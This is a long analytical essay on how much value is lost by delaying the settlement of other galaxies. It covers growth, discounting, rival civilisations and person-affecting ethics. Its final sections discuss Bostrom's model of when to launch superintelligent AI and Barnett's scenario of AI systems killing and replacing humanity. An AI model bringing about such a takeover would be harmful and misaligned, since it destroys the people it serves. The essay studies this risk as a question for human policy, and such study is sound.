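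Settling other galaxies wouldn't sustain population growth for long. In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1991) calculates that a population growing by 1% a year would multiply by about 2.7 × 10^86 in 20,000 years. Human bodies would then need more mass than exists within 20,000 light years, the farthest that settlers could travel in that time. Doubling the time would give settlers at most eight times as much space, but it would square the factor by which the population grows. Ng argues that even growth of 0.001% a year would eventually require more mass than is available.

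A defender could reply that value can grow without more matter, because people might find ways to make life better and better with the same number of atoms. Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that this is conceivable and calculates how much better life would have to get. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world economy now produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 300 million times today's annual output. Even if every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year, 2% annual growth would reach that total value in about 9,150 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

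Karnofsky thinks that people who knew how to arrange matter to produce so much value would probably approach the limit quickly rather than keep improving by 2% a year for thousands of years. Ng considers a similar possibility, in which genetic engineering raises our capacity for happiness a millionfold or even a trillionfold. Ng argues that further increases would eventually require larger brains, so the limit on mass would apply again.

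This shows that steady growth over the whole stellar era would have to be extremely slow unless the final level were almost unimaginably high, though it doesn't prove that value per atom has a ceiling. Suppose value per year multiplied by 10^100 over 10 trillion years. The growth rate would be about 2.3 billionths of a percent a year, and a one-year delay would lose about one part in 43 billion, less than the loss from the outer shell. The delay loses 2% only if growth is fast right up to the end, which is most plausible if the end is near. Growth at 2% for 500 years multiplies value by about 20,000, which is not obviously physically impossible.

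Ord mentions dark energy as a resource that might never stop growing. The total amount increases as space expands, and if anyone could extract usable energy from it, the supply would far exceed all others. But its growth would depend on the age of the universe, not the time since departure, so late settlers would find as much of it in each galaxy as early ones.

Averaging over possible futures raises a harder problem. MacAskill points out that there is a nonzero probability that value will grow exponentially for ever, and that such a future would be worth so much more than any other that it might dominate the expected total. A civilisation that grew at 2% a year for 10,000 years would have a total value about 5 × 10^87 times that of the present year. By comparison, if each of 10^23 stars supported as much value as the Earth does now for 10 trillion years, the total would be 10^36 times that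 of the present year. Even if the growing civilisation had only a one in 10^50 chance of arising, it would account for about 98% of the expected value, and a one-year delay would lose nearly 2% of the expected total.

MacAskill writes "I hate this argument" because it lets an extremely small probability decide everything, but he also thinks that rejecting it requires a difficult judgement about which possibilities to ignore. The same problem arises, much less severely, when a small chance of a long future outweighs a likely short one. A person can consistently act on odds of one in a hundred and refuse to act on odds of one in 10^50, though it is hard to say exactly where between them the cutoff should be.

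### Discounting the future

A constant discount rate has the same effect as exponential growth, even if value per year never grows. Delaying the whole future by a year loses a share of its discounted value about equal to the discount rate, so at 2% a year the loss is again about 2%. A delay of D years at a discount rate r reduces the weight of every future good to 1/(1 + r)^D of what it was.

The reason for the loss is different, though. With exponential growth, the delayed civilisation ends before it reaches what would have been its best year. With discounting, it may miss nothing, because if its end is also delayed by a year, people enjoy all the same goods a year later. The 2% then reflects only how much the person doing the calculation prefers earlier goods.

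Discounting is also a poor argument for hurrying to other galaxies. At 1% a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts about 1/21,000 as much as a life today. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so anything settlers achieve there would count for almost nothing, however soon they left. Someone who discounts at this rate has much more reason to speed up medical progress over the next century than to settle other galaxies.

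Economists have good reasons to discount future money. People can invest money now and have more later, and future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will mean less to them. Ord argues that neither reason applies to wellbeing itself. He also rejects impatience as a reason, as did economists including Arthur Pigou and Frank Ramsey. Another argument for discounting is that an endless future would otherwise have infinite total value, which could not be compared with anything. Ord avoids this problem by considering only futures that end. He adds that discounting would not always solve it, because value might grow faster than the discount rate reduces it.

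Ord is also troubled by how discounting affects the case for progress. If faster progress brings the end closer, it may reduce the total amount of good, and impatience would then be the only reason to want it. He describes this as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

Refusing to discount also raises the question of how much people today must sacrifice. A reviewer of Ord's work in The New York Review of Books agrees with him about discounting, but warns that we risk becoming "moral slaves" to the future if we must give all of it full weight. Someone could accept this objection and limit each generation's duties without treating later lives as less valuable.

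A more widely accepted reason to discount is uncertainty, since people may not survive to enjoy later goods. Ng (2016) would discount future wellbeing only for this reason, at 0.01% a year or less. A one-year delay would then lose up to one part in 10,000 of future value. This loss is the chance that the civilisation dies out while it waits, so applying the discount after already counting the danger of waiting would count the same risk twice.

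### When extra galaxies add less

The outer shell contains one in 5.5 billion of the reachable galaxies. It contains the same share of the value only if the last galaxy is worth as much as the first. Many people doubt this, perhaps because they think that a second galaxy full of happy people is worth less than the first, or that beyond some size a civilisation gains nothing by growing.

If value per year grows more slowly than the number of galaxies, the loss from delay shrinks further. If it grows as the square root of the number of galaxies, a small percentage loss of galaxies causes half that percentage loss of value, so a one-year delay loses one part in 11 billion. If it grows as the logarithm, so that each doubling of galaxies adds the same amount, the loss is about one part in 130 billion. If one settled galaxy already achieves everything worth achieving, the outermost galaxies add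 no value, and a one-year delay loses only a year of the stellar era, or one part in 10 trillion.

Ord's graph can't represent a view on which each extra person adds less value the more people have ever lived, but the share of value lost to a delay is still easy to estimate. If total value were the square root of all the star-years in which people live, a delay would again lose half as large a share as in the basic case.

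Extinction would still lose everything the future would have contained, so these views strengthen the case for accepting a delay that improves the chance of survival. MacAskill notes that survival is especially important if value has a low ceiling that almost every surviving civilisation would reach. He thinks improving the quality of the future may matter more than making it last if we care mainly about average wellbeing, or if extra people add little once there are many. A pause that led to better institutions could then be worthwhile even if it did not make survival more likely.

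Distant settlements are also less valuable for some goals. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a paper on why ancient alien civilisations might be dormant, distinguishes goals that require contact from those that don't. Happiness in a remote galaxy may be good even if nobody elsewhere ever knows of it. But if the aim is knowledge that a whole civilisation shares, there is little point in settling places from which no signal can ever return.

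Settlers in the outer shell could never send a message back. Messages can return only from within half the radius of the affectable universe, a region that contains about 2 billion galaxies. Counting only these galaxies excludes most of the total but doesn't change the share lost to delay. A one-year delay moves this inner limit half a light year closer, and its radius is half as large, so the share lost is still one in 5.5 billion.

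### Saving resources for a colder universe

A civilisation might gather matter and energy now and use them much later. Settlers who reach a galaxy late would then lose only what had been used up or scattered before they arrived.

Stars use up very little of their mass, since even a burned-out one keeps more than 99% of it. Other processes use up more. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a galaxy like ours turns about one solar mass of gas into stars each year, and some 2.5% of that ends up in black holes, where it is no longer available as ordinary matter. In a galaxy with 50 billion stars of half the Sun's mass, settlers who arrive six years late would lose about six parts in a trillion to black holes. By comparison, a one-year delay loses 180 parts in a trillion through the outer shell of the reachable universe.

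Ord suggests that his model could represent a stock of resources with a small change, replacing value per year with the resources a civilisation acquires per year. MacAskill thinks this changes the model considerably. Suppose a civilisation goes through its whole history 1% faster and so ends sooner. If it produces 10 units of value a year and would have lasted 1,000 years, it now ends about ten years early and loses about 1% of its total value. If it instead has a fixed stock worth 10,000 units and uses all of it either way, it loses no value by ending early.

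Sandberg and colleagues argue that saving the stock could also let it support much more computation. They rely on Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasure by working reversibly, so that every step can be undone, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. Each correction needs less energy when the surroundings are colder.

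Faint radiation left over from the Big Bang fills the sky, and its temperature is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. It cools as space expands, and after about 1.4 trillion years it will settle near 10^−30 degrees. The same energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. By that estimate, the mass of the Earth alone, converted into energy and used late enough, would support more computation than the whole observable universe could if it were used up now. Once the sky reaches its final temperature, waiting longer brings no further gain from cooling.

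Ord treats this as an upper bound, because nobody knows whether hardware could work reliably at such temperatures. Sandberg and colleagues suggest a more realistic limit of about 10^−8 degrees, at which quantum effects become the main cause of errors. The sky will reach that temperature in around 270 billion years, and waiting until then would still multiply the amount of computation by roughly 270 million.

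If most of what a civilisation values happens after such a wait, leaving late makes hardly any difference inside the region it can still reach. A million-year delay makes settlers hundreds of billions of years late at the galaxies just inside the edge, but even there they would arrive well before the sky reached its final temperature. The civilisation loses only the outer shell, so the share lost is again one in 5.5 billion for each year of delay.

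Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the claimed benefit of waiting. Erasing a bit means moving disorder somewhere else, and Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the radiation that fills the sky. But the universe contains many other things that could absorb it. For example, a civilisation with a hot store of matter and a cold one could run an engine on the heat flowing between them. The engine could power the erasures and push the disorder into the cold store until both stores reached the same temperature. The number of bits erased depends only on how far from equilibrium the stores were at the start, not on the temperature of the sky.

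Waiting for a colder sky would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter within reach and used up every such difference. Its only remaining source of power would then be the gap between its own temperature and the sky's. It would gain almost nothing from the cooling if it exploited each tiny drop in the sky's temperature as it happened, but could perform far more erasures if it waited for the sky to reach its lowest temperature. Even then, Bennett and colleagues think it could do better by trapping some of the radiation in an insulated container and using it as another store, for as long as it had spare matter to build containers.

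Their criticism looks strong, since Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that other physical resources can be used for erasure and give no detailed model of why disorder should have to go into the sky. If it is right, a civilisation could start computing as soon as it arrived without giving up a much larger output later. It would also have a reason to reach unattended stars promptly, because they waste useful temperature differences by shining into empty space. But the amount wasted in a few extra years would be tiny compared with the loss of the outer shell.

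## Rivals who want the same galaxies

In all the cases so far, a galaxy that settlers have not yet reached either remains available or drifts out of range. If rivals want the same galaxy, settlers who start late may lose it to them. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the rivals start from far away or from the same place.

### A boundary that moves half as far as the delay

Suppose two painters work from opposite ends of a 100-metre fence, and each paints 10 metres an hour. If both start on time, they meet in the middle and each paints 50 metres. If one starts an hour late, the other has already painted 10 metres, and they split the remaining 90. The late painter paints 45 metres, a loss of 5, which is half of what they could have painted in the missed hour.

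If two civilisations expand towards each other at the same speed and neither can drive the other out, each keeps the space it reaches first. If they start 2 billion light years apart at the same time and travel at light speed through static space, they meet halfway after a billion years. If ours leaves D years late, the other has already crossed D light years of the gap and we get half of what remains, so the meeting line moves towards us by D/2 light years. The result also holds on the comoving map of expanding space, because the expansion slows both fronts equally.

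If such rivals surround us, our territory is roughly a sphere with a radius of a billion light years. A one-year delay takes half a light year off the radius, so the share lost is

3 × 0.5 / 1 billion = 1.5 parts in a billion

This share is about eight times the figure for a universe without rivals, because the sphere is smaller, but the layer lost is still very thin. At the density Ord uses, the sphere holds about 3.8 million galaxies. Delay loses one of them about every 180 years on average, compared with three a year when there are no rivals.

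More generally, if the fronts would meet M years from now, a delay of D years loses a share of about 3D/(2M). Speed cancels out, as it does in an empty universe.

### How near the boundary might be

Nobody has found another civilisation, so estimates of M come from models. Their main evidence is that our galaxy seems unclaimed. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that craft launched 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies, but apparently none did.

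Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, uses a model to turn this into a limit. The model has three inputs: how often a galaxy launches a wave of self-spreading machines, how fast the wave travels, and when the first waves could have started. At a tenth of light speed, waves from one galaxy in a million would have filled half the universe by now. Near light speed, one in a billion would be enough. If ten times as many galaxies launched waves, at either speed, only about one galaxy in a thousand would still be free.

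To estimate when we would meet another expanding civilisation, we need a model that runs into the future, not just a limit on how common such civilisations are. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) use one in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* to explain why humans appeared so early. They assume that advanced life must pass several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of passing n such steps grows as the n-th power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Nearly all advanced life should then appear trillions of years from now, on planets around long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues suggest that we are early because expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no unoccupied space where anyone like us could arise.

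In their model, "grabby" civilisations all spread at one speed, visibly change the regions they hold, and never die out unless another civilisation displaces them. The three parameters come from different observations:

- The history of life on Earth suggests a power between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle value.
- Our own date serves as a sample of when such civilisations begin, which sets how common they are.
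- We see no altered regions in the sky, which suggests that they expand at more than half the speed of light. If they were slower, we would probably see some of them long before they arrived.

On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, that means a radius of roughly 0.2 to 1.5 billion light years. Our descendants would meet their first neighbour in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues give exact figures for two scenarios. In the faster one, the chance of a meeting within 6 million years is 1%.

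| Time until the fronts meet | 1-year delay | 1,000-year delay | Million-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never meet | 1 in 5.5 billion | 1 in 5.5 million | 0.02% |
| 2 billion years | 1 in 1.3 billion | 1 in 1.3 million | 0.08% |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 670,000 | 0.15% |
| 200 million years | 1 in 130 million | 1 in 130,000 | 0.7% |
| 6 million years | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4,000 | 23% |

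The table assumes that neighbours are equally close on all sides. Since the times from Hanson and colleagues are for the nearest neighbour only, the real shares would probably be smaller.

Earlier models by the physicist S. Jay Olson did not use hard steps. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, Olson (2015) worked through 81 scenarios that varied the expansion speed, the history of galaxy-wide extinction events and how late humanity appeared compared with similar civilisations. A typical result is one new expanding civilisation per billion years in a sphere 5 or 6 billion light years in radius. In nearly all scenarios, the nearest one we could see is at least 250 million light years away, and often much farther. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, cites Olson for distances of about a billion light years.

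A visible edge at that distance would be closer than it looks. We would see it as it was a billion years ago, and if it were moving toward us at half the speed of light, it would since have covered half the distance. If we left now at the same speed, we would meet it in about 500 million years, only 250 million light years from home.

An empty sky is weak evidence against rivals if they expand quickly, because they would arrive soon after the light that reveals them. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, puts the chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth at 1 − v³, where v is its expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. The chance is 88% at half the speed of light and 27% at nine-tenths. The calculation uses the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers like us exist. Olson's formulas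 also imply that the share of the universe already claimed is equally likely to be anything from none to all of it, with an average of one half. Kipping's rough version of the same reasoning favours a universe about 63% full.

The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three models are based on our own existence in an unclaimed galaxy, and philosophers disagree about how to reason from such evidence. Kipping also notes that other researchers have strongly challenged the hard-steps idea. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion must be visible, since machines might spread without changing a galaxy's appearance. Hanson and colleagues accept that, if so, we could no longer infer a high expansion speed from the empty sky.

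There may also be no rivals close enough to reach the same galaxies. Two civilisations that start more than 33 billion light years apart and set out today can never meet, because each can cover at most 16.5 billion. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues for a lower limit on how often technological civilisations arise, which reduces the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. But that limit covers technological civilisations of any kind, and perhaps very few of them ever expand.

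Even fairly close neighbours would not change the earlier advice about pauses. The gain from the ten years of safety work in the earlier examples would be about 740,000 times the loss if we met the neighbours in a billion years, and over 4,000 times the loss if we met them in only 6 million years.

### Rivals who start from the same place

If two groups leave the same solar system at the same speed, the later one finds every galaxy already occupied, so no boundary forms between their territories. If the first to arrive keeps what it claims, leaving a year late is as bad for the second group as leaving a million years late.

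For this to happen, the first group must be able to launch craft towards nearly all the reachable galaxies before anyone else starts. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that it could. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The early collectors power further mining, so the work speeds up and takes only 31 years. The swarm then launches small craft, each carrying a machine that can copy itself from local materials on arrival.

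The launch time depends mainly on the mass of that machine. The main assumption is 30 grams, based on what seeds and bacteria can do, and the upper limit is 500 tonnes.

| Speed as a share of light speed | Galaxies targeted | Launch time with 30-gram machines | Launch time with 500-tonne machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
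| 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

They target fewer galaxies than the earlier speed table lists, because their craft coast all the way and they count only bright galaxies.

How much a group loses to a rival by starting late depends on how long its launches take. Suppose two groups launch at the same rate, and each starts with the galaxies the other leaves until last. If they begin together, each gets half. If one begins h years late, and launching to every galaxy would take either group T years, the late group loses a share h/T of its half. At 80% of light speed with 500-tonne machines, it loses one part in 11,400 by starting a year late and about 9% by starting a thousand years late. With 30-gram machines, it loses its whole half by starting six hours late.

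The late group might not get to launch at all, since both groups would need Mercury and there is only one. But the plan could easily fail. Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust are the most vulnerable. If large dust grains were ten times as common as they assume, even getting beyond the Local Group would be difficult.

A late group can still win with faster craft. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that, for a journey of a billion light years at close to light speed, waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the craft about one part in a billion faster. Armstrong's forum post *To reduce astronomical waste* similarly advises a civilisation to take its time and then go very fast. One commenter imagined a fleet at 95% of light speed, followed a million years later by another at 99%, and thought the first would arrive first only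 within 40,000 light years. The correct distance is about 24 million light years, but that region contains only about 50 galaxies beyond the Local Group.

Another commenter objected that this advice suits only a civilisation that is alone or can speak for everyone. If a group stays at home to do research, others may occupy all the surrounding space. They could then block the group's launch, copy its faster engines, or use their new resources to build faster craft. In Sandberg's example, a group with most of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it flew straight there, but it can arrive in 214 if it collects resources nearby first. To win the race, it must spend between 7 and 40 years collecting.

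If everyone waits until technology can improve no further, Sandberg expects the richest group to win, because it can always build faster craft. A poorer group's best chance may therefore be to leave early and in secret. This assumes that nobody can gain by seizing a galaxy from its first owner. Sandberg argues that the defenders could destroy the galaxy's resources rather than give them up, so an attacker would use more resources than it gained.

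### One group waiting, or everyone

If every group waits a year, the order of arrival stays the same and each loses only its part of the outer shell. The large loss comes from waiting while others go. With two equal groups, small machines and a one-year pause, the outcomes for our group are:

| | The other group leaves now | The other group waits |
|---|---|---|
| **We leave now** | half of the galaxies | practically all |
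| **We wait** | practically none | half, less one part in 5.5 billion |

Now suppose that the ten years of safety work cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, and that a catastrophe would destroy both groups. Each group can expect 45% of the galaxies if both leave at once and 45.5% if both wait, but a group that leaves while the other waits can expect 90%. Both prefer a shared pause to a race, yet each does better by leaving, whatever the other does. Trust alone does not solve this, because a group that is certain the other will wait can still nearly double its expected share by leaving.

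An enforceable agreement to divide the galaxies in advance could remove the incentive to leave first. It would have to be in place before departure because, as Sandberg points out, nobody can enforce coordination over such distances. We cannot make such an agreement with aliens we have never met, but a short delay loses very little to them anyway.

Even groups that do not want the galaxies might join the race. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilisations that would happily leave the universe empty but fear what others might do with it. Each could send "police probes" everywhere as a precaution, and these would look just like an attack to the others.

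### Galaxies in other hands

How much is lost when a rival takes a galaxy depends on what the rival does with it and on who is judging. A group that cares only about its own descendants or its own religion may count it as a total loss. Someone who values happiness wherever it occurs will judge the loss by how happy the new inhabitants are. If a galaxy in a rival's hands is worth a fraction k of what it would be worth in ours, the loss is 1 − k for each galaxy that goes to a rival.

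| What the rival does with the galaxies | k | 1-year delay, aliens a billion years from meeting us | 1-year delay that lets a local rival go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses them as well as we would | 1 | about 1 in 10 trillion | practically nothing |
| Achieves half as much | 0.5 | 0.75 in a billion | half |
| Guards them but leaves them empty | 0 | 1.5 in a billion | everything |
| Fills them with as much suffering as we would have created happiness | −1 | 3 in a billion | twice everything |

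In the first row, the alien case still involves a small loss because our remaining galaxies stand idle for an extra year.

Good neighbours also make our extinction less bad from an impartial point of view, since they would eventually settle our region. If we would have met them in a billion years, they would reach our galaxies on average about 500 million years later than we would have, so our extinction would lose only about one part in 20,000 of the region's 10 trillion years of starlight. The case for caution still holds because delay matters less too. To justify a one-year pause, the extra safety it brings must be at least one part in 500 million if the neighbours are as good as we are, and one part in 670 million if they are worth nothing.

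With local rivals, whether a group should hurry can depend on k, the value it places on a rival's success relative to its own. This is because a catastrophe might destroy everyone, while losing the race only changes who gets the galaxies. Suppose hurrying would raise the group's chance of winning from 25% to 75%, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it doesn't hurry. If the group sees no value in its rival's success, it should be willing to hurry even if that raises the risk to nearly 70%. If it thinks the rival would do 90% as well, it should refuse to hurry if that raises the risk above about 15%.

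## When only people alive today count

The calculations so far count everyone who might ever live in another galaxy. On some moral views, preventing those people from existing harms nobody. A delay then matters only for its effect on people alive now, and the loss can be a sizeable share of everything that counts.

### Who can lose from a delay

On *person-affecting views*, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. The people who count are those who exist now or will exist whatever we decide, because a person who never comes into existence isn't deprived of anything.

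In a note to the 2003 article, Bostrom explains why future generations do not count in practice, even though people will presumably go on having children. Which children will exist depends on which sperm meets which egg, and almost any change in people's lives alters that. A ten-year pause in an important technology would affect when people meet, move house and start families, and before long the world would contain different people from those it would have had without the pause. The pause would make none of them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, apart from fetuses and fertilised eggs, for which Bostrom makes an exception.

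The outer shell of the reachable universe hardly matters for the 8 billion people alive today, because even a craft that left without delay would take hundreds of billions of years to reach it.

The loss is much greater if the delay also holds back medicine. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of everyone alive. If a future technology could prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, each year of delay would lose about that share of the people who count.

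| What the delay holds back | 1 year | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only spacecraft | practically nothing | practically nothing | practically nothing |
| A technology that could prevent most deaths | 0.8% of people now alive | everyone | everyone |

The 0.8% of people who die each year is over 40 million times the share of reachable galaxies lost in a year. This difference is large enough to reverse the conclusion about the ten years of safety work in the earlier examples if only people alive today count. Almost 8% of them would die ordinary deaths in those ten years, which is about seven times the 1.1% gain in the chance of success.

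### Speed against safety

Bostrom addressed this problem in 2003, in the fourth section of *Astronomical Waste*. He argued that what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do depends on whether anyone now alive could live to benefit from settling space.

Suppose first that nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from space colonization. Sudden extinction would then cut about 40 years from the life of each of the 6 billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. Lowering its probability by one percentage point would save 60 million people in expectation. Bostrom puts the importance of preventing extinction in the same broad range as that of reducing poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore consider it very important, but not more important than everything else, and might do more good by working on whichever problem suits them best.

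Some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from expansion into space if researchers learn to stop ageing. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below 1%, given how poor technological forecasts have been. Even a 1% chance of billions of years of excellent life could be enormously valuable to these people.

This depends on whether one person can make good use of so many resources. Bostrom concedes that extra wealth soon stops making people much happier, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental abilities, which may not lose their value in the same way.

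If possible future people don't count, extinction would still be terrible for people alive today, but so would dying of old age shortly before a breakthrough that could have prevented it. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that people alive today will die before the breakthrough, while a total utilitarian should still choose safety whenever it conflicts with speed.

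### A model of when to launch

In the 2026 working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom quantifies this trade-off for superintelligent AI, which might kill everyone or might deliver cures for ageing and disease. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, where refusing is also dangerous.

The simplest version of the model has two main inputs. People now alive have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and stay there, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer life expectancy than never launching when

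(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If a successful launch gave people an average of 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never leaves out the possibility of waiting until the technology is safer. Bostrom therefore adds a rate at which research reduces the risk, and looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most years of life on average. These are some of Bostrom's results:

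| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | wait 14 years |
| 10% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 9 years | wait 14 years |
| 50% | wait 7 months | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | wait 8 months | wait 1.3 years | wait 1.7 years | wait 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. The longest waits come when research speed is between these extremes and the risk starts high.

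If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people now alive is eight months, and the risk at launch is still almost 19%. The same assumptions gave a best wait of 29 years for humanity as a whole in the section on pauses. Binder's forum post *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* similarly concludes that people who care only about their own survival should accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

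The eight-month figure is too short even within Bostrom's model. Bostrom sets the annual death rate at 2.5% so that people have an average of 40 years left. The actual rate is now about 0.8%, because most people are young or middle-aged. Putting 0.8% into the same formula gives a best wait of about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the best wait is clearly years rather than months.

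The best launch date depends as much on other assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the model favors launching immediately. Discounting later years of life by 3% a year makes it best to wait 29 years, because 1,400 years of life then count for only about 33. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

A more elaborate version separates building the system from putting it into use. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, the system is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and the best pause after the system is ready is about nine months. If people could also speed up the building, the best plan would be to finish it immediately and then pause for 16 months, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The system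 would then launch almost four years before it would otherwise have been ready.

People alive today would not all want the same launch date. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while the young and healthy can wait with less risk. Better medicine from another source would also make waiting less dangerous. If people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90%, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a ten-year wait does today.

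### Replies to the model

The paper considers only the interests of existing people, and Bostrom adds that it does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note to the forum version, he says he originally planned to include an analysis covering future generations, but has left it for later work "which might never get done".

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this a poor excuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls the restriction a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions while still publishing them. He also objects that the model measures people's wellbeing but leaves out most of what they want. Many people care about what happens after their death, and few would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom's paper also doesn't address consent. Häggström thinks a step this large should have the agreement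 of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom replied to similar criticism on the forum that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible ethics, so its implications are worth knowing. He also replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still have the final say. These replies are a fair defence of doing the calculation but a weaker one of the paper's wording, since the paper's conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without repeating that this holds only if future generations don't count.

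Forum readers also disagreed about how many people share the view. One pointed out that governments plan for the centuries that nuclear waste will stay dangerous. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people now alive, and that counting all possible future people equally fits their behavior even less. Both can be right, because a person can care much less about future people than about living ones and still care a great deal about extinction.

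Another reader criticized the model based on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% an average of 1,400 years each would yield the same life expectancy as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone those years. Most people would find the first launch monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the second is worse, because the first leaves 240 million survivors who could have descendants.

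Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%, not that a risk that high is acceptable. The later models add some factors it omits, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing people selected by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if their consequences are equally good or bad, and that the lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others.

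The reader answered that a smaller number does not remove the problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's timing model gives a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. A lottery with the same risk for each person would kill about 2.5 billion people. Many moral theories accept Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing progress, but it counts for less when people knowingly launch something with a 32% chance of killing everyone. The model also leaves this distinction out, which suggests that life expectancy alone is a poor guide to such a choice.

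### If AI replaced humanity

Someone who accepts that future people matter can still reach a similar verdict on delay. In the essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, published on 26 January, Barnett (2026) gives two reasons to set aside Bostrom's 2003 comparison when the danger comes from AI.

Nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years. Experts disagree even about what a housing policy will do within 20 or 30 years, despite having plenty of data. Barnett would therefore judge a delay by its effects over the coming decades, as we do with most other decisions.

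Extinction caused by AI would also differ from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid could leave a lifeless planet, but AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still exist, and could build a civilisation and settle the galaxies themselves. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be a disaster for 8 billion people, but civilisation might still continue and spread through space, so the loss would not be astronomical.

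We then have to compare only the lives AI might take with the lives it might save. Barnett would accept a one-year delay to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to lower it by one. Counting lives supports both judgements. Lowering the risk by ten percentage points saves 800 million lives in expectation, while 62 million people die in a year. Lowering it by one point saves 80 million, while 620 million people die in ten years. Barnett estimates nearly a billion deaths in a decade, which is too high at the present rate. He also doubts that a pause would reduce the risk much, because aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly through widespread use.

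The objection about prediction doesn't fully apply to extinction. Most policies can be reversed or overtaken by events, but extinction is permanent, so at least one of its long-run effects is easy to predict. Charlie Guthmann, replying to the essay, argued that if the long-run harms are too uncertain to count, we shouldn't assume the medical benefits either, which also depend on slow drug trials and political choices.

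The replacement objection raises a harder problem for Bostrom's comparison, though his argument covers more than Barnett acknowledges. For Bostrom, existential risks include both extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of potential. A universe full of machines would be such a loss if the machines achieved little of value, but not if they achieved as much as people would have.

AI can be treated like the rivals in the previous section. If AI would achieve 90% as much as humanity, letting it replace us would lose 10% of the future. Lowering the risk of replacement by one percentage point would then be worth 0.1% of the future, which at the impartial exchange rate would justify a delay of 5.5 million years if waiting were safe. A one-year delay would cancel the gain from that reduction only if AI would do as well as humanity to within one part in 55 million.

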